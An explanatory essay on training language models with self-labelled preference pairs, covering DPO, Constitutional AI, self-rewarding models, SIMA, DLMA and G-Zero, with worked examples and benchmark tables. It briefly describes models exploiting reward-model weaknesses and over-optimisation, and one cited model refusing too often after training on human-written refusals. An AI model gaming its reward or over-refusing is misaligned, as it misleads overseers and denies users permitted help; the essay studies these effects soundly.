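# Training a language model on preference pairs it has judged itself, and whether its general ability survives

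## What preference pairs are and why a model might label its own

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, then on sample answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), and then usually on preferences, which are records of which of two answers is better. At first people made those records, but since about 2024 some researchers have had the model in training make them instead. The model writes several answers to a prompt, then criticises and ranks them in response to a second prompt, and training raises the probability of the answers it ranked higher. This is meant to improve a chosen skill without human labels, but the model may learn from its own errors or get worse at other things.

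### Pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked better (chosen) and the other worse (rejected). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred the second. Most people find comparing two answers much easier than writing an ideal one, which is a large part of why developers collect comparisons.

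A pair gives an order and nothing else. To learn from many such orders, developers need some account of how hidden quality produces visible choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a judge preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is

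$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two answers have equal scores, the judge picks each one half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher wins about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 2 points higher wins about 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of them. The training method described next depends on this property.

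### From human feedback to DPO

The older way of using such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that predicts the hidden score. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers with high predicted scores. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But the labels were noisy, since the contractors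 agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

The last step of RLHF maximises a quantity with two terms:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training began. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that difference. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate. Without it, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may drift from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

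Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same goal needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on a short derivation. For any reward function, the best possible model under the objective above has a known form: take the reference model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divide by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

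$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer the model could conceivably give, which is far too expensive to compute. But $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. So it cancels. What remains is a loss that training can minimise directly on the pairs:

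$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the set of pairs $\mathcal{D}$; $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one; $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The logarithm of this fraction, $h(y)$, is the answer's log-ratio, which is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if training has made it less probable. The answer's implicit reward is $\beta$ times its log-ratio. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.

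In an example pair with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that several later experiments use, training has brought the chosen answer to a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer to −3, making it about a twentieth as probable. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.474. The gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. It is scaled by $\beta$ and by a weight of σ(−0.5), about 0.378. The table compares this pair with the same pair before training and with the same pair when its labels are swapped.

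| State of the pair | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Partly learned | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Partly learned, labels swapped | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

The weight on each pair shrinks as the model's ranking comes to match the label, so pairs the model has already learned affect training less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

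Each log-ratio is measured against the reference model, and $\beta$ scales the gap between the two log-ratios to give the margin. A margin of 0.5 requires a gap of 5 at $\beta$ = 0.1, but only 1 at $\beta$ = 0.5. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference before a pair counts as learned. Training can still make the chosen answer less probable. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one give the same margin and loss as +2 and −3, even though −1 and −6 mean that both answers are less probable than under the reference model.

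### Who supplies the labels

Rafailov and colleagues assumed that people would label the pairs, but their loss does not depend on who chose the better answer. At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had already given part of that choice to a model in *Constitutional AI*, which aimed to train an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels for harmfulness. First, a model answered prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised its own reply using a written principle and rewrote it, sometimes several times with different principles, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. Next, the fine-tuned model gave two answers to each harmful prompt, and a language model picked the better one in a multiple-choice question that cited a principle. The researchers trained a preference model on these picks and used it to provide the reward for reinforcement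 learning.

The written "constitution" had around ten principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. They still used human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human feedback alone. The researchers called the second stage reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) and warned that automating supervision could obscure how decisions get made.

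The labelling model does not have to be stronger than the model in training. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites experiments in which RLAIF beat supervised fine-tuning with a labeller of the same size as the trained model. The same model can also do both jobs, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), where a model scores its own answers, trains on the resulting pairs with DPO, and then starts another round.

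"Self-generated preference data" can mean several different things, and much of the confusion about whether the approach works comes from treating them as the same. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) samples four candidate answers to each prompt from the Japanese model it describes. These answers are on-policy data because they come from the model in its current state. A different model, gpt-oss-120b, scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) uses a similar method with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as the scorer. In both projects, the model writes its own answers, but an external model judges them.

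*Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a less obvious case. It trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on the model's own rankings of its answers, but the ranking prompt included the correct answer from an existing dataset. Checking an answer against a key is much easier than judging it unaided, and the key adds information the model did not supply, so a good result with a key is weak evidence that the same model could manage without one. A self-critic in the full sense sees only the prompt, the candidate answers and perhaps a list of criteria, and has to find the errors itself. The resulting preference, the self-label, is the model's own only under those conditions.

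### The case for self-labels

The first reason to use a model's own labels is that they cost less than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that an AI label costs about 6 US cents and a human label 67. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher pay of experts and the work of setting up the AI labeller, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but a tenfold gap leaves a lot of room for error. Some projects can't get human labels at all. The Cantonese developers, for example, collected no human preferences because they lacked the resources. An external AI judge provides most of the same saving, and a model that judges itself saves only the further expense of running or paying for a second model.

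Yuan and colleagues make a more ambitious argument. They say human labels may limit a model to human performance, and a frozen reward model cannot improve while the language model trains. If one model does both jobs, getting better at answering may also make it better at judging, and each round could start with better labels than the last. Unlike the argument from cost, this one requires self-labels. It also depends on the model's judging improving round after round, which has to be tested, and Yuan and colleagues expect the effect to level off in realistic settings. Bai and colleagues, who express a similar hope, say AI supervision can keep up with stronger systems only if the supervisor's ability grows in proportion and the supervisor stays aligned with what people intended.

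The remaining argument is that the training data should match the model's own mistakes. To create rejected answers, some earlier methods had an outside model add non-existent objects to correct descriptions of images. Wang and colleagues argue that the model in training might never have made those errors, in which case it learns little from avoiding them. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of chosen answers in safety training. Refusals written by people, to which the model assigned very low probability, made it refuse too often and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of things it had learned before. Refusals that the model itself had produced, under a suitable instruction, taught it to decline unsafe requests without either side effect. *G-Zero* (2026), a method in which a model generates its own training material, also draws both answers in a pair from the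 same model, arguing that this suits a loss anchored to a reference model.

I find that this evidence supports less than it first seems to.

Answers are on-policy when the model being trained writes them, so a developer can use on-policy answers with an external judge, as the Japanese and Cantonese projects do.

### Two doubts

A model that has learned something false is likely to state it in an answer and then approve that answer when judging it. DPO cannot detect the resulting wrong label. At the start of training, wrong and right labels both get a weight of 0.5. If the model has since moved towards the better answer, the wrong label gets more weight, as the last row of the table shows.

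There is some direct evidence that models are poor at guiding their own judging. In *C2* (2026), a study of models that compare answers, one judge averaged 55.0% accuracy without a rubric (a list of criteria for the case at hand) and 52.8% with rubrics it had generated itself. The drop is small, and the test measured the judge's accuracy without training a model on its verdicts. Still, the rubrics should have raised accuracy if the model could identify the right criteria.

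Training on human feedback has a related weakness, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls over-optimisation. The training score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines, because the score only approximates quality. When a model labels its own pairs, that approximation comes from the model's own judgements.

The other doubt is whether the training harms abilities the pairs don't cover. Developers build a set of pairs to improve a particular skill, such as following instructions or describing images accurately. General ability is performance on tasks the pairs were not meant to change, which might be arithmetic, translation or recalling facts. The DPO loss is calculated only on the answers in the pairs, so it can fall steadily while general ability gets worse.

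Researchers call a loss of this kind an alignment tax. The term is often associated with InstructGPT but is older. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and meant by it any competence one gives up by insisting on an AI that robustly tries to do what one wants. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured it for a very light intervention, a long prompt of sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. With the prompt, their smaller models wrote worse Python code, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote somewhat better code, so the tax can evidently be negative.

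InstructGPT narrowed the term to the sense that matters for preference pairs, which is the loss of general ability caused by training a model towards preferences. Ouyang and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, their model scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), and on French-to-English translation. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training reduced the losses considerably, but the model still trailed GPT-3 on reading comprehension and translation. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) used the term for a case in which catering to human preferences impaired a model's handling of multi-turn conversation.

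In the InstructGPT results, adding the pretraining text clearly changed the test scores but hardly changed how often the contractors preferred the model's answers. The researchers would have had little reason to suspect such losses if they had relied on preference ratings alone.

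## Two complete procedures, from prompts to trained model

The causes of wrong labels and lost abilities depend on details that a summary leaves out, such as who wrote the prompts and what the judge could see. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues published those details for a text model, and Wang and colleagues published them for a vision-language model. The models are old, but the procedures are still a fair starting point. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) treats much the same self-rewarding loop as standard.

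### Self-rewarding language models

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it on two small sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public dataset of prompts with answers that people wrote and ranked.

One set taught the model to answer. It held 3,200 English instructions, all from the opening turn of a conversation, with the answers people had ranked highest. The other set taught it to judge. Open Assistant has rankings but no written judgements, so the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on the first set alone and had it write a justification and a score for each ranked answer. They kept these outputs only where the scores put the answers in the same order as people had. A large share of the scores were 4 out of 5, so they also discarded some of the 4s to balance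 the set, which left 1,630 judging examples.

When the researchers left out the judging examples, they got 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, instead of 3,964 and 6,942 from the same number of new prompts. The model sometimes failed to give a score in the required format. The scores it did give tended to converge on 4, and answers with equal scores cannot form a pair.

The first round started with M1, the researchers' name for the model trained on both sets. The new prompts for this round came from a different model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. Each request to it contained eight sample instructions, six from the human-written set and two generated by a model. The researchers then filtered the new prompts by length, keyword and similarity to existing ones. They generated the whole pool in advance to save time. In a small check with 30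 requests, M1 and its successors could also write new instructions, although the successors tended to start answering them.

M1 generated four answers to each prompt, which differed because it chose each token at random according to its probability. A temperature of 0.7 made the likely tokens even more likely, and a top-p of 0.9 restricted the choice to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%.

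M1 then became the self-critic. A new prompt showed it the instruction, one of the answers and a rubric worth up to five points, which add up as follows:

1. The answer is relevant and gives some information, even if it is incomplete.
2. It deals with a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basic elements of the question in a useful way.
4. It is direct, comprehensive, well organised and clearly written as an AI assistant would write.
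5. It fits the question perfectly, with nothing superfluous and with signs of expert knowledge.

No point depends explicitly on whether the answer is true. A fluent, well-organised answer containing a false statement could earn four points under the rubric, unless the model detected the falsehood and rated the answer as less useful because of it. The prompt also includes an instruction to draw on web search, which the researchers note the model could not do. They chose the additive format because an earlier multiple-choice version had worked much worse.

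The model wrote a justification of up to 100 words and then the score. Because its scores vary between attempts, the researchers averaged three for each answer. For each prompt, they used the answer with the highest average as the chosen answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer, and dropped the prompt if the two averages were equal.

An invented case shows what this does. Suppose the model gives the four answers these scores:

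| Answer | Three scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | Chosen |
| B | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 | None |
| C | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | Rejected |
| D | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | None |

Averaging makes ties rarer, since three whole-number scores have 16 possible averages and a single score has only six possible values. But one extra point in one of the three attempts can create a pair. If all four answers had scored 4 every time except for a single 5, the answer with the 5 would have become the chosen one. DPO does not use the size of the gap, so that pair would count as much as one with a gap of three points.

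Most of the text generated in this procedure is judgments. Each prompt takes four answers and 12 scorings, so the 10,906 pairs from both rounds required at least 43,624 answers and 130,872 scorings. The actual totals are higher because the prompts the researchers dropped also needed answers and scorings.

The researchers trained M1 on the 3,964 pairs from the first round, with β at 0.1 and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that fell from one millionth to one ten-millionth. They used batches of 16 pairs, so one pass through the data takes about 248 updates. To decide when to stop, they saved a copy of the model every 200 updates and had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare each copy's answers to 253 validation prompts with those of the previous copy.

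In the second round, the resulting model, M2, wrote and scored its own answers. This produced 6,942 pairs, and DPO on those pairs turned M2 into M3, the final model. The researchers also tried a simpler scheme, in which they added 11,254 answers with perfect scores to the supervised fine-tuning data and used no rejected answers, but they found no version of it that helped.

The pairs contain answers and no judgements, so neither round of DPO trains the model to judge. If its judging improves, as Yuan and colleagues report, the improvement must be a side effect of training it to answer. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* does train judging directly in one of its diagnostic experiments, by adding pairs of verdicts on the same answer. In each pair, the chosen verdict is the one that agrees with an oracle, a separate source of labels.

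People wrote the 3,200 answers and supplied the rankings behind the 1,630 judging examples. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had aligned with over a million annotations, wrote the questions, and Claude 2 helped decide how long to train. But neither model answered a training prompt or scored an answer. The model in training labeled all 10,906 pairs without an answer key, so the labels meet the definition of self-labels.

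### SIMA

Wang and colleagues called their method SIMA, for Self-Improvement Modality Alignment. They applied it to two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and VILA-7B. They mainly aimed to reduce hallucination, which here means describing objects or details that are not in the image.

Wang and colleagues reused prompts from the data each model had already been fine-tuned on. For LLaVA, this was LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a dataset of questions about images with a reference answer to each. They sampled 17,000 questions from two of its categories, detailed description and complex reasoning. For VILA, they took the same number from that model's own instruction data.

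The model wrote two answers to each question. For one it used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. For the other it sampled at a temperature of 0.8. The same model then compared the two, without any extra training as a judge. The critic prompt contained the image, the question, the reference answer and both of the model's answers, followed by three criteria:

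- **Objects.** The answer should mention few objects that are missing from the reference answer, and describe the others correctly.
- **Relationships.** It should misrepresent the relationships between objects as little as possible.
- **Attributes.** It should describe the characteristics of objects accurately.

The prompt included two worked examples of the required format, in which the model had to write a reason and then name the better answer. The model gave no scores and could not declare a tie, so it had to pick a winner even when two answers were nearly identical.

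For training, the researchers used the same DPO loss as before, with the image added to the prompt. They did not adjust all of the language model's weights. Instead they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made of two much thinner matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA.$$

The rank $r$ is the narrow dimension that $A$ and $B$ share, and $\alpha$ scales the correction. The settings $r = 128$ and $\alpha = 256$ multiply the correction by two. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 1 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. The learning rate was one ten-millionth, except for the projector, which converts image features into input for the language model and had a rate 200 times higher.

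Training took little compute. Three epochs (passes through the pairs) took 15 hours for the 7B model on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. One epoch took 7 hours for the 13B model and 6 hours for VILA.

Wang and colleagues trained the 13B model for only one epoch because further training overfitted it to the particular preference pairs and worsened its performance elsewhere. Its score on MM-Vet, a test that combines several vision and language skills, rose from 36.1 to 38.3 after one epoch, then fell to 37.6 after two and 35.9 after three. The 7B model was still at or near its best on most tests after three epochs. Anyone copying the method would therefore have to find the stopping point for each model, even with the same kind of data. Wang and colleagues compare epochs on the same benchmarks they use to report their results, and they mention no separate validation set. Choosing the best epoch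 this way slightly inflates the final scores.

### One image question from start to finish

Wang and colleagues print one case in full. The prompt is to describe the main features of an image of an outdoor market. The reference answer includes people browsing, a man in front of a fruit stand, another man wearing a backpack, many bananas and some apples.

The greedy answer described a lively outdoor market with bananas, apples and oranges, several shoppers, and a backpack in the background. The sampled answer described at least four people, apples and oranges, a backpack on the right of the image and a cell phone. It did not mention bananas, which take up most of the fruit stand.

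In its critique, the model objected that the sampled answer included a phone and a backpack that were not in the reference answer. It praised the greedy answer for its account of the market and for its detail about the bananas, apples and oranges. Its verdict was for the greedy answer, and the resulting pair was:

| Part of the pair | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The market image and the request to describe it |
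| Chosen | The greedy answer, with the bananas and without the phone |
| Rejected | The sampled answer, with the phone and without the bananas |

The researchers consider this verdict correct, but some of the reasons behind it are wrong. Both the reference answer and the greedy answer mention a backpack, so the backpack was no reason to prefer either. The model also praised the greedy answer for mentioning oranges, which do not appear in the reference answer. These errors don't affect training on this pair, because DPO uses only the two answers and the label, not the critique. But bad reasons are less likely to lead to the right verdict next time.

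The pair also has limits that a better critique would not remove. If the oranges are a hallucination, the pair does little to correct it, since both answers mention them. The sampled answer is penalised for mentioning the phone because the reference answer leaves it out, even though the phone may be in the image. A reference answer that describes the main features of a market will leave out many real objects, and a critic that follows the criteria closely will penalise an answer for mentioning them.

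### What the three criteria contribute

When the researchers gave the model the same two market answers without the three criteria, it began its critique with the same complaint about the phone and the backpack, but then judged the sampled answer closer to the reference answer and picked it. This swapped the chosen and rejected answers, so DPO would have pushed the model in the opposite direction.

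Wang and colleagues then tested the criteria on the whole procedure by having the 7B model judge the same set of its own answers with and without them. The verdicts differed for about a fifth of the pairs. For 500 of the pairs, the researchers picked the better answer themselves. The model's choices matched theirs 89.8% of the time with the criteria and 78.2% without. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could read images, matched them 95.6% of the time with the full prompt.

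The researchers who compared the answers had also designed the criteria, and may well have had them in mind when they chose. They preferred the second answer in 317 of the 500 pairs, so a critic that always picked the second would have agreed with them 63.4% of the time. Even so, the improvement is large. If the human choices are right, the criteria cut the share of wrong labels from 21.8% to 10.2%, or from roughly 3,700 to 1,700 of the 17,000 pairs.

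The researchers also trained the 7B model on each set of pairs. The table shows some of the results. Lower is better in the first row and higher in the others.

| Test | Before training | Trained without criteria | Trained with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucinated object (CHAIR) | 50.8% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
| Hallucination, graded by GPT (MM-Hal) | 2.04 | 2.12 | 2.30 |
| Objects in image sequences (Mementos) | 39.29% | 41.55% | 46.08% |
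| Behaviour in image sequences (Mementos) | 23.02% | 23.92% | 26.03% |
| Open questions about varied images (LLaVA in the Wild) | 63.4 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Combined vision and language skills (MM-Vet) | 30.5 | 31.5 | 31.6 |

The criteria mattered a great deal on some tests and hardly at all on others. On CHAIR, which counts hallucinated objects, the pairs made without criteria gave 9.3 of the 9.9 points of improvement, although probably about twice as many of their labels were wrong as in the pairs made with criteria. They gave only about a third of the improvement on MM-Hal and the object score in Mementos, and none of it on LLaVA in the Wild. Testing only on CHAIR would therefore have made the criteria seem hardly worth writing. The researchers report one run of each version, so the smallest differences may be noise.

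Fixed criteria also have drawbacks. SIMA's three all concern description, but some of its 17,000 questions ask for complex reasoning, and no criterion covers whether an argument is coherent. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025), which trains a vision-language model to judge, removed fixed criteria from its critic prompt. The paper argues that a model given GPT's criteria may only reproduce GPT's judgements, and that a model without them has to work out for itself how to compare two answers. Its critic could do without them because it was trained on preference labels from people or GPT-based annotators. SIMA's critic had no such training and got all its guidance from the prompt.

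### The reference answer

Wang and colleagues give two reasons for showing the critic the reference answer. First, they argue that judging a text answer is largely a matter of form, helpfulness and harmlessness, while an answer about an image can be checked for accuracy, which requires a reference. Second, they note that the model had already trained on these reference answers during instruction tuning, so the critic prompt gives it no new information.

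The second argument is right about the data, but I think it is wrong about the supervision. SIMA collects no new labels and calls no other model while it makes its pairs. But a model that has trained on an answer can't necessarily recall it, and if it could reliably reproduce the reference answers, it would have little need for SIMA. The reference answers also came from outside, because the LLaVA developers had used GPT-4 to write them. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of SIMA as self-improvement "without external data or third-party AI models."

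SIMA can only use questions that already have a trusted answer, so it could not learn from, say, photographs that users upload. The experiments also do not show how much the reference answer contributes, because the researchers never removed it. The critic could still see the reference answer when it scored 78.2% agreement "without metrics", so how well LLaVA would judge without that answer is unknown.

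The researchers also tried using the reference answers more directly, with the reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. SIMA did better than this on most tests, so the benefit does not come from the reference answers alone. It seems to help that both answers in the pair are the model's own.

Other researchers have since tried to do without an answer key. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) describes a method that breaks a model's long description of an image into single facts and asks the same model a yes-or-no question about each. A description ranks higher if the short answers agree with it. The method needs no reference answer, human label or outside critic. But it assumes the model makes fewer mistakes on short questions than in long descriptions, and it would miss a mistake that appears in both.

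### The choices side by side

The two methods use outside information at different points. Yuan and colleagues used human answers and rankings before the first round and then had the model do the scoring, while Wang and colleagues gave the critic a reference answer for every pair.

| Step | Yuan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2 70B, before any instruction training | LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and VILA-7B, after instruction training |
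| Preparation for judging | 1,630 training examples | Two demonstrations in the prompt |
| Prompts | New ones, written by Llama 2-Chat 70B | 17,000 from the model's own instruction data |
| Candidate answers | Four, sampled at temperature 0.7 | One greedy, one sampled at temperature 0.8 |
| What the critic sees | The instruction, one answer, a five-point rubric | The image, the question, the reference answer, both answers, three criteria |
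| What the critic produces | A justification and a score, three times | A reason and one choice |
| Forming the pair | Highest average against lowest; ties dropped | Preferred answer against the other |
| DPO training | β of 0.1, batches of 16 | LoRA with rank 128, batches of 1 |
| When to stop | Claude 2 compares saved copies | Three epochs for LLaVA 7B, one for the others |
| Rounds | Two | One; up to three in a separate test on the 13B model |

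## Producing the candidate answers

A judge can only choose among the answers it is given. If the answers are all equally good, even a perfect judge can't produce a useful label. If they differ mainly in tone or length, training will mainly change those. Developers therefore determine much of what the model can learn from a pair when they choose the prompts, the number of answers and how the model generates them.

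### Prompts, number of answers and temperature

Prompts that a model nearly always answers well, or nearly always badly, yield few useful pairs. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers include both a correct and a wrong one is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. With four answers, this chance is 87.5% for a question the model gets right half the time, but only about 19% for one it gets right either 95% or 5% of the time.

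The mix of subjects in the prompts matters too. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used DPO to train two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, on the models' own answers, which an external reward model had scored. They took 20,000 English prompts covering nine kinds of task from a public instruction dataset and translated them into six other languages. EuroLLM improved less consistently on maths than on coding and creative writing, which the researchers attributed to the smaller share of maths prompts.

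Sampling more answers per prompt widens the gap between the best and the worst. The table gives this gap in standard deviations, assuming answer quality follows a normal distribution. The last column applies if 2% of answers contain a flaw the judge mistakes for a strength, such as a confident but invented citation.

| Answers per prompt | Expected gap between best and worst | Chance that at least one has the flaw |
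|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 4% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 8% |
| 16 | 3.53 | 28% |
| 64 | 4.69 | 73% |

If the judge always ranks a flawed answer first, the last column also gives the share of pairs whose chosen answer is flawed. Going from four answers to 64 slightly more than doubles the gap but makes the flaw about nine times as common among chosen answers. Random errors do less harm. If they vary as much as quality does, the true gap between the top-scored and bottom-scored answers still grows, from about 1.5 with four answers to 3.3 with 64. Extra samples are therefore worth drawing when the judge is merely noisy, but not when it has a consistent weakness.

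Zhang and colleagues generated 64 answers per prompt, or 1.28 million per language, because earlier work had found that the benefit levels off beyond about 60. The self-rewarding models used four answers per prompt, and SIMA used two.

Temperature controls how much the answers vary. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the less likely one is chosen 20% of the time at a temperature of 1, 12% at 0.7, and about once in a million draws at 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used 0.7 for EuroLLM and 0.1 for aya-3B, so aya-3B's 64 answers could diverge only where two tokens were almost tied. A very high temperature, by contrast, can produce rejected answers that are bad because of a token the model would rarely choose in normal use.

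Answers can differ in wording without differing much in quality. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, ran the self-rewarding method on Llama-3.1-8B as a baseline and checked its pairs with an external reward model. The chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one in only about 51% of pairs, hardly better than chance. They argue that repeated samples from one prompt were too alike for the model to tell apart. But a poor judge would also produce this figure, and an 8-billion-parameter model may well judge poorly.

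### Making one answer better by construction

Developers can help the model with one of the two answers and label that answer as chosen, rather than relying on chance to make one better. They then train the model on both answers paired with the original prompt, without the help, so that it learns to produce the better kind unaided.

One way to produce a pair of answers is to give the model opposite instructions. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called DLMA, in which Llama 2 answers two versions of each prompt. One version describes the reply as a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and the other as an "illegal, unethical, toxic response". The answer to the first version becomes the preferred answer in the pair. On a set of safety prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, the resulting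 7B model won 53% of comparisons and lost 24% against a model trained on pairs whose two answers came from the same version of the prompt.

The method assumes that the model follows both instructions, but it sometimes does not. For example, the model was asked for the easiest way to make someone cry. Under the ethical instruction, it suggested telling them that you never loved them and had been faking it the whole time. Under the toxic instruction, it suggested cutting onions.

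To catch such cases, DLMA computes a score from the model's own probabilities:

$$R = \log\frac{\pi(a_1 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_1 \mid p_-, q)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_2 \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(a_2 \mid p_-, q)}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the good and bad instructions, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the answers written under them. $R$ is high if the good instruction favours $a_1$ more than it favours $a_2$. The onion pair scored −6. On the safety prompts, GPT-4 preferred the answer written under the good instruction in 18% of pairs with a negative score and in 80% of pairs with a score above 30.

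DLMA limits the score $R$ to between −40 and 40, then subtracts 0.2 × $R$ from the margin in the DPO loss. It does not use the score to swap or discard pairs. At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5, while DLMA gives a pair with a score of 30 a weight of 0.998 and the onion pair a weight of 0.23. The onion pair still pushes the model towards the crueller answer, but less than half as hard as in ordinary DPO.

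Giving the model opposite instructions for the two answers in a pair suits qualities it can vary on request, such as politeness or caution. This method is less suited to factual accuracy, because telling the model to be correct does not supply facts it lacks.

In *G-Zero*, a model called the Proposer writes a request and a short, specific hint for answering it. A second model, the Generator, answers the request once with the hint and once without, and the answer written with the hint becomes the chosen one. In an example from the Proposer's instructions, the request is for a resignation email to a manager, and the hint is to begin with gratitude for specific experiences, keep the reason for leaving brief and end with a concrete offer of help.

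The Proposer learns through reinforcement learning to write requests and hints that change the Generator's behaviour. Its reward, with deductions for long hints and repetitive requests, is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\Big],$$

where $a_1, \dots, a_T$ are now the tokens of the answer written without the hint, $a_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$, and $h$ is the hint. A $\delta$ of 0.05 means that the hint makes each token of that answer about 5% less probable on average. This should happen when the unaided answer was weak and the hint contains something the Generator was missing. But $\delta$ measures how much the hint changes the Generator's predictions, and a misleading hint can change them as much as a helpful one. No judge checks that the hinted answer is better. The paper proves a performance guarantee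 for an idealised version of the method, but the guarantee is useful only if wrong labels do little to distort the training data.

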